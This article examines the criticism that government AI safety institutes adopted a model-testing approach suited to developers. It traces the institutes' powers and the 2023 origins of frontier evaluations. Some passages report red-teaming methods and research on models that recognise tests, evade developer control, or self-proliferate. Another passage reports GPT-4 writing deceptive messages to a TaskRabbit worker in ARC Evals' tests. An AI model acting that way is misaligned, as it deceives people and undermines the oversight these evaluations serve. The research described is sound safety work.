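# The criticism that government AI safety institutes adopted a way of testing AI that suits its developers

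## What the critics claim, and the terms of the dispute

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed. Most of the institutes have no power to regulate. They mainly test the most capable AI models, usually with access that the developers choose to grant.

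The critics include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, and the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that concentrates on the power of technology companies. Taken together, their objections are that governments adopted a way of testing AI that suits the companies that develop it, and so neglected the law on who pays when AI causes harm, the control of the industry by a few firms, and the study of AI products in everyday use. Defenders reply that testing was the fastest way for governments to build state capacity, meaning the ability to understand and act on a subject without relying on the firms they oversee, and that officials did not choose it at industry's request.

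### The institutes and their powers

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations are the centre of their work. In this field the word means a systematic test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it:

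| Jurisdiction | Body | Main work | Standing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | No regulatory powers |
| US | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | No regulatory powers |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | No regulatory powers |
| EU | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Regulates the whole EU market for AI |
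| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | Possibly similar to the first three |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | Possibly similar to the first three |
| France | AI Evaluation Centre | Research, innovation, evaluations | More weight on innovation |

These bodies cooperate through a network that also includes Australia, Kenya and South Korea, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name.

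The British body, UK AISI for short, grew out of a task force that the government announced in April 2023. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute would not regulate, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or designate any system as "safe". It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

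Despite its funding, UK AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Pre-release access, which lets an outside body test a model before the public gets it, proved fragile that autumn. The White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report the paper cites. Access returned after 17 days. A House of Commons committee has since listed the lack of statutory access among ten weaknesses in British safeguards and called for a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

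The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Most documents in the dispute call it CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On its CAISSI page, NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. NIST has announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are among the companies that have agreed to evaluations before release.

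An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept that access voluntary and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research.

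### Testing a model and studying a product

The institutes direct most of their effort at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People dispute which models count as frontier, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this when it founded UK AISI. Companies build products on top of a model, such as chatbots, search tools and specialised apps. Model-level testing measures what the model can do, or what someone can make it do, apart from any particular product or user.

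Suppose a company builds a medical-advice app on a frontier model. It writes instructions about tone and scope, connects the model to a library of clinical guidance, adds a chat window and sells the app to parents of young children.

One way to test the underlying model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Testers might ask the model a thousand paediatrics exam questions and count the right answers. This gives them a single score that they can easily reproduce and compare across models. But in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan quote Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, who object that a developer can inflate the score by training the model on the questions.

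In red teaming, by contrast, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. Here they might disguise a request, invent a role for the model to play or keep pressing it over a long conversation until it recommends a dangerous dose or leaves out its warnings. They end up with a list of failures and some sense of how much effort each one took. If they find none, the model may be robust, or the attackers may have run out of time or ideas.

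Deployment-context research studies an AI product in the setting where people use it, including its effects on them. In the parents' case, researchers would ask whether they mention the rash, whether they wait a night longer to call a doctor than they would have without the app, and whether those who write in a second language get worse advice. Answering these questions takes usage records, interviews, reports of things that went wrong and, ideally, a comparison with families who do not have the app. The findings can be better or worse than the model's exam score suggests. An app can be harmful even though its model passes easily, because worried users leave out the one symptom that matters. A mediocre model can be used safely in an app that only retrieves approved passages and displays a clinic's phone number.

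Some institutes have begun to work on a middle ground, in which testers examine the finished app, with its instructions and its library, in simulated use. Singapore AISI observed in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a large share of evaluation research has dealt with the model, while people use AI through applications. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the AI Verify Foundation, describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation notes that a clinical application tolerates less error than a customer-service chatbot, and that connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more points of failure. The standard for passing therefore depends on how the application is used, and a tester who has only the model can at best guess that.

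The British government originally planned for its institute to study more than the model itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned evaluations of "societal impacts", including psychological effects, privacy harms and bias, and expected to conduct some of them after a model's release, with usage data and incident reports. Critics who ask UK AISI for research on AI in use are therefore asking in part for work that the department set out in the institute's founding document.

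### Liability, market structure, capture and crowding out

Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm, enforced through courts. If the app tells a parent to wait and the child suffers lasting injury, liability law determines whether the family can recover money from the app's maker or the model's developer. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets a stated condition, such as passing a test. When the condition is a test, whoever designs it helps decide who can sue.

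Even the most thorough test of a model would not reveal market structure, meaning how many firms control models, chips, cloud computing and data, and how those firms depend on each other. An app maker, for example, may have only a handful of models to choose from, and may rent its computers from a company that also sells a rival app.

Agenda capture is influence over which questions a public body studies. The more familiar worry about regulators is that industry sways their rulings. An institute that issues no rulings is safe from that, but not from agenda capture. Agenda capture is also harder to spot, because people have to notice what the institute didn't study.

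Crowding out happens when one line of work receives money, staff, attention or legislative time that another would otherwise have had. This is difficult to show because it depends on what would have happened without the first line of work. If a government funds testing and does nothing about liability, the testing may have displaced work on liability, or the government may never have planned any.

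### Method, origin and displacement

Critics of the institutes make three claims. They say that tests of models cannot show that products are safe, that developers' interests shaped the choice of this method, and that testing crowded out other work. Each claim can be true while the others are false. Officials with no regard for industry's interests could have picked a weak method because it was quick. A company could promote a good test out of self-interest. An excellent test, chosen honestly, could still use up all the time that ministers have for AI.

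Critics make different parts of the charge, and none of the texts discussed here makes all of it. Just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that the British approach was failing to give adequate assurance of safety, and called for evaluations in context and for statutory powers. This is the claim about method, along with a complaint about access. AI Now's 2023 argument that audits risk entrenching the largest companies bears on the claims about origin and displacement, but it concerned audits and was made before any institute existed. The criticisms collected by Araujo and colleagues include the institutes' excessive specialisation and a closeness to industry that "might affect their impartiality". Kore and Dhawan report a suspicion that governments may use the institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation.

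The two sides disagree less about method than they appear to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" and that there may be fundamental limits to what they can assess, so the government already accepts that a test cannot certify a product. The two sides still dispute how well results carry over from the model to the product, and whether companies or ministers treat a completed test as a clearance. Evidence for the critics would be a set of products that did harm although their models had done well on tests for that harm, or studies in which model scores failed to predict what happened to users. Evidence against them would be flaws that testers found in a model and developers repaired before any product inherited them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and link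 to the annual report of its own parent department. That supports the usefulness of testing, but not the inference the critics reject, that a clean test means a safe product.

The criticism of the testing method may also be right about medicine but much weaker about cyberattacks. A model that can write working attack code can do so in almost any product that puts few limits on users, whereas the quality of its medical advice to a frightened parent depends heavily on the app and the parent.

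Dated documents are the best evidence of whether the institutes' way of testing came from developers. Proposals from developers that officials later copied would support the claim, as would test subjects that an institute dropped after a company objected. Earlier proposals from people with no stake in the companies would count against it, as would developers' resistance to testing. Much of the evidence that people actually cite is consistent with either answer. The AI Security Institute lists a vice-chair who once led the governance team at OpenAI and a research director who came from Google DeepMind, but a government that wants people able to test frontier models has few other places to hire them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money. A company might do that because the tests never hurt it, or because it prefers a competent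 tester to an ignorant regulator, so developers' support for the arrangement is weak evidence that they caused it.

Displacement is the hardest claim to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without an institute. It would be strong evidence if a minister cited the institute as a reason to postpone a liability bill, or if a budget moved money from studying AI in use to testing models. Evidence against the claim would include new money that no other programme lost, or equal neglect of liability in countries without an institute. The American institute's budget of $10 million a year can hardly have taken much from other programmes, so the claim there has to rest on attention and legislative time. Another explanation is possible in that case. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the Trump administration treats model safety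 as a matter of national security, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An administration could make that political choice with or without a testing body.

Work missing from an institute may also be going on in other parts of government. When Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed UK AISI, he said in a statement to Parliament that the institute did not focus on bias and discrimination because his department dealt with them elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports work on bias. This is the right kind of answer to the claim about displacement, but how strong it is depends on how much money and staff that other work received.

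## 2021 to spring 2023: the case against audits, and early proposals for government testing

Before AI safety institutes existed, critics of the technology industry argued that testing displaces stronger remedies. They first made this argument about audits of algorithms. These audits check systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces, most often for unequal treatment of different groups. On 11 April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a chapter against relying on such audits, "Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits", in its annual report. Nine days later Anthropic, a company that develops frontier models, publicly urged Congress to fund government testing of such models.

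### AI Now's case against audits

AI Now credited audits by journalists and independent researchers with drawing public attention to harm. One example was Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. But AI Now objected to policy that relied mainly on audits and two related tools, impact assessments and rules that open company data to researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, already required audits. Bills in the US Congress proposed impact assessments and access to data. In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that endorsed independent audits.

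The argument starts with what auditors examine, which is mostly a system's technical performance in conditions closer to a laboratory than to ordinary use. An auditor might find that a hiring program makes mistakes equally often for men and women without asking whether managers ever overrule it, whether past discrimination shaped the records it learned from, or whether an employer should screen people this way at all. The audit also leaves out how the company makes money from the system and what power that gives it over others.

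Audits are also procedural. An audit law requires a company to inspect, document and disclose, but prohibits nothing. A company can therefore comply without changing its product, and AI Now expected large firms to absorb the expense "as a cost of doing business". For these reasons, companies resist audit requirements less than bans, which makes the requirements easier to pass into law.

Vague standards make this worse, because the auditor decides what to look for when no law defines the harm. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to audit for systemic risks to fundamental rights. AI Now thought this was broad enough to let a company or its hired auditor choose the least threatening questions. Deloitte, one of the large accounting firms, had already proposed using its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, had said she would never audit Facebook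 because its harms were too diffuse for any template.

From these points AI Now concluded that audits displace structural remedies. It argued that officials and campaigners spend their effort on audits, companies gain legitimacy from taking part, and the job of finding harm falls to outside researchers and the people harmed. In the full report, *2023 Landscape*, Kak and Myers West (2023) called instead for bans, moratoria, antitrust action, limits on data collection, and rules that make a company show that its product is fit for release. They compared the release rules to government regulation of food and medicine.

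Better audits would not have satisfied AI Now either. It welcomed the recommendation in NIST's framework to look at a system's social setting as well as its code, but noted that the framework was voluntary and asked why a firm would reshape a product against its own commercial goals. It added that proposals to involve affected communities demand the most work from the people with the fewest resources. Unlike critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which a year later asked for evaluations in context, AI Now opposed making evaluation the main policy, however well it was done.

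### How far industry led

AI Now said industry had taken the lead in auditing, citing tools and programmes for checking algorithms at Microsoft, Salesforce, Google, Meta, Twitter, IBM and Amazon. It also noted that companies could easily drop such work. Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams in March 2023.

AI Now also quoted Jordan Crenshaw, who testified for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, at a House hearing on 29 September 2022. Crenshaw called it "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and said, "We support voluntary frameworks like we see at NIST." *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022) lists him as vice president of the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he also praised NIST for meeting the Chamber's members while it drafted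 the framework, recommended the process to other agencies, and noted that civil society groups had commented on the drafts.

This evidence shows that companies liked voluntary checks and were quick to supply them, but not that they invented the approach. The company tools for which AI Now gives a date come from 2020 or later, whereas ProPublica's journalists audited a criminal risk score in 2016 and Gender Shades followed in 2018. Outsiders developed audits to embarrass companies, and the companies then adopted their own version.

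Washington state offers better evidence of audits displacing stronger rules. Many campaigners there wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, but the legislature instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation. Both the call for a ban and Microsoft's preference are on record, although Kak and Myers West do not show that the ban would have passed without the weaker bill.

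Later experience with audit laws only partly supports AI Now's argument. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) reviewed the audit provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. They warned that traditional auditing firms could crush ambitious research methods through standardised procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines, much as AI Now had feared. But they also found that the EU had copied its liability rules for online intermediaries almost word for word from a directive of 2000. Legislators added audits without removing or strengthening those rules.

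AI Now made an exception for inspections by regulators. It cited the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithm, and two cases from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator. One concerned the targeting of political advertisements. The other led in 2022 to a fine of more than £7.5 million for Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, and an order to delete British data. In each case the regulator started from a defined standard of harm, asked whether the company had broken it, and also used other evidence, such as testimony from executives. So AI Now accepts technical examination by a public body when the results have consequences under a legal standard.

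### Proposals for governments to measure AI

The idea that governments should measure AI themselves developed separately. In August 2021, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed public investment in this work. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They thanked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Clifford, who later helped the British government prepare the Bletchley summit, for discussions and comments on drafts. The acknowledgement shows that Amodei and Clifford knew of the idea early, but not that it came from Anthropic rather than Cambridge, or that British officials acted on it.

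Whittlestone and Clark argued that companies release AI systems faster than governments can learn about them, so governments react late and write hurried laws. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their model was NIST's testing of facial recognition. In 2019 the agency evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems continuously, because companies keep updating them and old results may no longer hold.

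Whittlestone and Clark wanted to take evaluation away from industry. Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure in public hands, even if contractors did some of the work. Officials would then get information suited to their decisions, build up skilled staff and depend less on third parties. Without public investment, they predicted, companies would fund measurement bodies that served "narrow commercial interests". They also worried that companies might capture the standards for the EU's planned checks on high-risk AI and "mark their own work". AI Now raised the same fear two years later, but it wanted to move policy away from evaluation.

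Much of what the paper proposed lies outside model-level testing. Its suggested pilot projects included a national record of harm from AI, studies of how sectors adopt it, and tracking who controls the necessary talent, computing power and data, so that officials would know whom to regulate. Critics later accused the institutes of neglecting the last two kinds of work, research on deployment and the study of market structure. The paper sought no special access for governments, which would analyse what any customer could buy, though it allowed for confidential exchanges with industry about emerging security threats. It also acknowledged that measurement would not be enough, because researchers would have to study how AI systems interact with social forces.

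Clark (2022) made a narrower proposal to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. He said that the government should use NIST to support testing before and after deployment, and compared the result to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. He also said that Anthropic tried to use every outside test that existed and "really can't get enough of them".

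In April 2023, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* proposed that Congress increase NIST's funding by $15 million over that year's level and add about 22 posts, which would double its AI staff. NIST had asked for an increase of $5 million and an estimated 11 posts. Part of the money would build a test facility for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, similar to the one for facial recognition. The facility would be voluntary and centrally run, and would help developers find risks before release and compare their models with the best available.

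Anthropic gave its reasons in an accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023). The company saw merit in other people's calls for new regulators, mandatory requirements or a pause in development, but recommended funding NIST as simpler and "shovel ready". It argued that regulators could not hold AI systems to safety thresholds until someone could measure the systems. Anthropic said measurement was not a panacea and listed independent audits and legislation among the tools that should go with it. It also hoped NIST's work would create a market for certifying AI systems.

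Clark conceded in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that such a proposal from an AI company was "a little weird". He said that if Congress did not fund NIST, industry alone would drive evaluation, because industry was spending the money. His argument is fair, but Anthropic also had an interest in the proposal, because it would get nonbinding tests that it wanted at public expense.

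### From bias audits to dangerous capabilities

By June 2023, Anthropic had described evaluations of advanced models as part of an "auditing framework" for AI, in a comment to the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (Anthropic, 2023). So it is reasonable to ask how much of AI Now's case against audits applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

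Anthropic's proposal has several of the features that AI Now complained of. A company had recommended a voluntary technical check as an easier first step than regulation, and the check would come from an agency whose voluntary methods businesses already praised. Anthropic called it a complement to laws. In 2025 it also recommended mandatory testing before release once models reached a certain level of danger, according to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025). But a legislature short of time may fund the easier step and stop there, whatever Anthropic intended.

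The proposed facility would also fall outside AI Now's exception for regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office had a law to enforce against Clearview, but in April 2023 no comparable legal standard limited how much help a model could give with a cyberattack. A tester who found that a model gave a lot of help could publish the finding or tell the company, but could not order the company to do anything.

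Anthropic answered that measurement has to come first, and on this point AI Now's position is weaker than it looks. Kak and Myers West wanted companies to prove that a product was fit for release, as drug makers must. Regulators can demand such proof only if they know what would count, and Anthropic said that the field had no widely agreed methods for measuring the risks. A critic can reply that the company should therefore not release a model until an adequate test exists. That rule would be much stricter than Anthropic's, but regulators would still need people who understand the tests.

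The analogy between the two kinds of test fails because the harms differ. Unfair treatment by a hiring program and bad medical advice depend heavily on the setting, but the setting matters much less when a model can write working attack code. The tests also differ in timing. Rejected applicants can already complain, and outsiders can test a product that is on sale, as the researchers behind Gender Shades did. If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, officials would want to know before anyone was harmed.

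*The Closing Window* (2026) takes this reasoning further, arguing that governments must track capabilities to know when to restrain AI development, and should require companies to report them. Testing would then lead to a strict rule instead of replacing it. But the paper concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. AI Now had rejected the premise in 2023, when Kak and Myers West complained that excitement about AI was drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals". This disagreement about which harms are urgent explains more of the dispute than the quality of the tests does.

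The remedies also differ. A ban on police use of facial recognition removes the harm that an audit would only describe. Breaking up a large AI company would not make its models less able to write attack code, and could leave several companies with such models instead of one. AI Now's remedies still apply to other harms from the same models. For example, Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT in March 2023 under data protection law, without needing a capability test.

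AI Now's chapter also covers researchers' access to company data, and this part applies to the later institutes better than its remarks on audits do. AI Now argued that when outsiders depend on a company for access, the company can decide who qualifies, refuse a request as impractical, or insist on reviewing the results before publication. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Whittlestone and Clark had largely avoided this problem by proposing that governments test only products on the open market. A voluntary facility for testing models before release has the same problem, because the developer has to agree to hand over the model.

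## 2023: how testing models became the institutes' main work, and who asked for it

On 24 April 2023, four days after Anthropic urged Congress to fund a voluntary test facility, the British government promised £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large amounts of data and people can use for many tasks. Ministers originally gave the Taskforce a different job, but little more than six months after the announcement it became the AI Safety Institute, whose main work was testing such models.

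### The Taskforce's first aims

Ministers described that job in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, and businesses and public services to adopt the technology widely. The Taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure and public procurement, partly to create openings for British firms, and the first pilots in public services would begin within six months. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

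The plan included safety mainly because adoption depended on it. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to use AI. The Taskforce would work with the sector on safety and reliability. Ministers did not propose that it test companies' models before release, and did not ask companies for access to them.

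This starting point casts some doubt on the claim that testing was what developers wanted from the British government. In April ministers were offering to buy AI and help build it, whereas a government test earns a developer nothing. But ministers wanted the money to help British firms in particular, and most of the leading developers were American, so those companies may not have lost much when the plan changed.

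### Where the method came from

A month later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described the kind of testing that the institutes would take up. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked for companies that develop frontier models, and the other eight came from universities, think tanks and non-profits. By the end of October, four of the 21 had roles with the British Taskforce.

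| Affiliation in May 2023 | Authors | Role with the Taskforce by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar, Mary Phuong, Nahema Marchal, Lewis Ho, Will Hawkins, Been Kim, Iason Gabriel, Vijay Bolina, Allan Dafoe | – |
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Daniel Kokotajlo | Leung: staff |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Ben Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung | – |
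| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jess Whittlestone | – |
| University of Toronto | Noam Kolt | – |
| University of Oxford; Collective Intelligence Project | Divya Siddarth | Secondment |
| University of Cambridge | Shahar Avin | – |
| Université de Montréal; Mila | Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board |
| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano | Advisory board |

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to measure whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations to measure whether it would tend to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as attacking computer systems, acquiring weapons and manipulating people, would be useful to a human criminal. Others would help a model evade its developer's control. These include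 situational awareness, which covers the ability to tell whether it is being tested, and self-proliferation, the ability to escape, earn money, buy computing power and run copies of itself.

Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself misbehaved. The developer should then release it only with very strong controls and very strong evidence about how it behaves.

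The developer would use test results to decide how to train a model and whether to release it. Before a large training run, it tests earlier or smaller models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It tests again at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, it delays or pauses the run, changes the training method, or trains a weaker model. Before release, it writes a risk assessment based on its own tests and the findings of outside researchers and independent auditors, then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If it releases the model, it widens access gradually, monitors the model in use, repeats the tests when an update could increase the risk, and restricts or withdraws the model if necessary.

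The developer makes most of these decisions, but Shevlane and colleagues also wanted governments to be involved. They wrote that in a mature system, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They advised policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluation, require external audits of highly capable models, and make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

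Governments later set up the testing but did not make it mandatory. Thirteen company employees had put their names to a call for mandatory audits, so the paper is poor evidence that industry wanted tests without consequences. It is not strong evidence of the opposite either, because a company's researchers do not decide its position on legislation. The paper also recommended that frontier developers "educate policymakers", and a company might shape a government's agenda that way without lobbying against a bill.

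Shevlane and colleagues made several of the critics' points themselves in the same paper. They left out structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They also left out harm from models that do an important job badly, such as the medical app that gives a parent poor advice. These exclusions cover much of what AI Now had written about the month before. The researchers warned that testers can miss capabilities, that a model might behave well because it recognised the test, and that people could trust good results too much and release a risky model. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. A government that used only this method would learn very little about market structure.

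The most practical work of this kind came from outside the companies. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, was a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano co-founded. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, and before Anthropic gave wide access to its model Claude, ARC Evals tested whether the models could spread on their own. In the GPT-4 tests, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. ARC Evals was independent in that it did not build the models, but it could test them only because the two companies let it.

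Researchers were meeting to discuss such tests before any government announced plans for them. Shevlane and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, held in February 2023, which Leung helped to organise.

### The turn to safety testing

The British government's change of direction became public on 18 June, when it named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. Officials said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a key focus in the coming months, ahead of an international summit. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, partly "to help build better evaluations". To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that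 built foundation models or safety tools for them.

Officials made this announcement only eight weeks after the adoption plan, without explaining why the emphasis had changed or whether they had requested the access or the companies had offered it. This is the largest gap in the record of who asked for testing. At least two people close to the decision, neither of whom had come from a frontier developer, could have suggested the idea without a company's help. Matt Clifford, who was advising on the Taskforce's development, already knew of Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal for government measurement. Nitarshan Rajkumar had interrupted his doctorate in April to join the department, and Hogarth later credited him with influencing many of its decisions on AI safety.

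The US administration started from the principle that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, which the White House stated in a fact sheet of 4 May, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). Seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to a public evaluation of their systems at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to the Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*.

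In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red teaming of new models before release, to check whether the models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, use tools dangerously or "self-replicate", and to look for societal harms such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on what they found. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the testing commitment did not cover existing models such as GPT-4, or harmful apps built on them.

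The administration presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect. Outside supporters included the non-profit Center for AI Safety. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, it strongly approved of tests for dangerous capabilities and hoped that binding measures would follow.

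By September the British government had settled on testing. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and described its mission as building a team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Hogarth, who wrote the report, did not mention the pilots in public services. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". That month a minister told Parliament that the aims of the coming summit included possible joint research on evaluating what models can do.

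Hogarth's other argument was about state capacity. When he arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had three years of it. He quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that the public sector lacked the will to lead on innovation. Hogarth set out to prove both men wrong by hiring. The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of frontier experience, which reached 50 in 11 weeks. Hogarth (2023) reported that by the end of October the total was 150 and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

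Many of those years were spent at the companies or at groups that worked closely with them. The first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three non-profit or academic centres for AI safety. The Taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals and with Trail of Bits, a security firm. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led safety evaluation for an OpenAI coding model, led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Leung was joining from OpenAI. It was also working with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

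Other recruits had different backgrounds. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger came from Cambridge. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new ways of governing technology, lent its two founders to design tests of social effects. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, joined in October to work on societal impacts.

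### Bletchley and the founding of the institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced on 26 October that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. On 1 November, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) set out a plan for an American institute inside NIST. The next day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met nine AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) at Bletchley Park.

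The statement from that meeting, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), commits the companies to very little. Participants recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring outside evaluation of frontier models, before and after deployment, and planned to invest in their own ability to evaluate them. Developers kept responsibility for safety testing. Nobody promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

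Officials described this in stronger terms. Sunak called it "a historic agreement" for governments and companies to test models together. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". But the statement allowed a private auditor to do the outside testing and let each company choose how much access to give. Companies' reluctance to give access soon became a separate dispute.

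Ministers had created the Taskforce to spread the use of AI, but when it became the British institute, it kept only part of its original mission. Evaluations came first among the institute's functions, followed by safety research and the exchange of information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI industry and skills.

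The institute's lack of legal power does not seem to have come from a bargain with the companies. The government had published its plan for regulating AI in a white paper in March, before any company promised access, and the department designed the institute to complement that plan.

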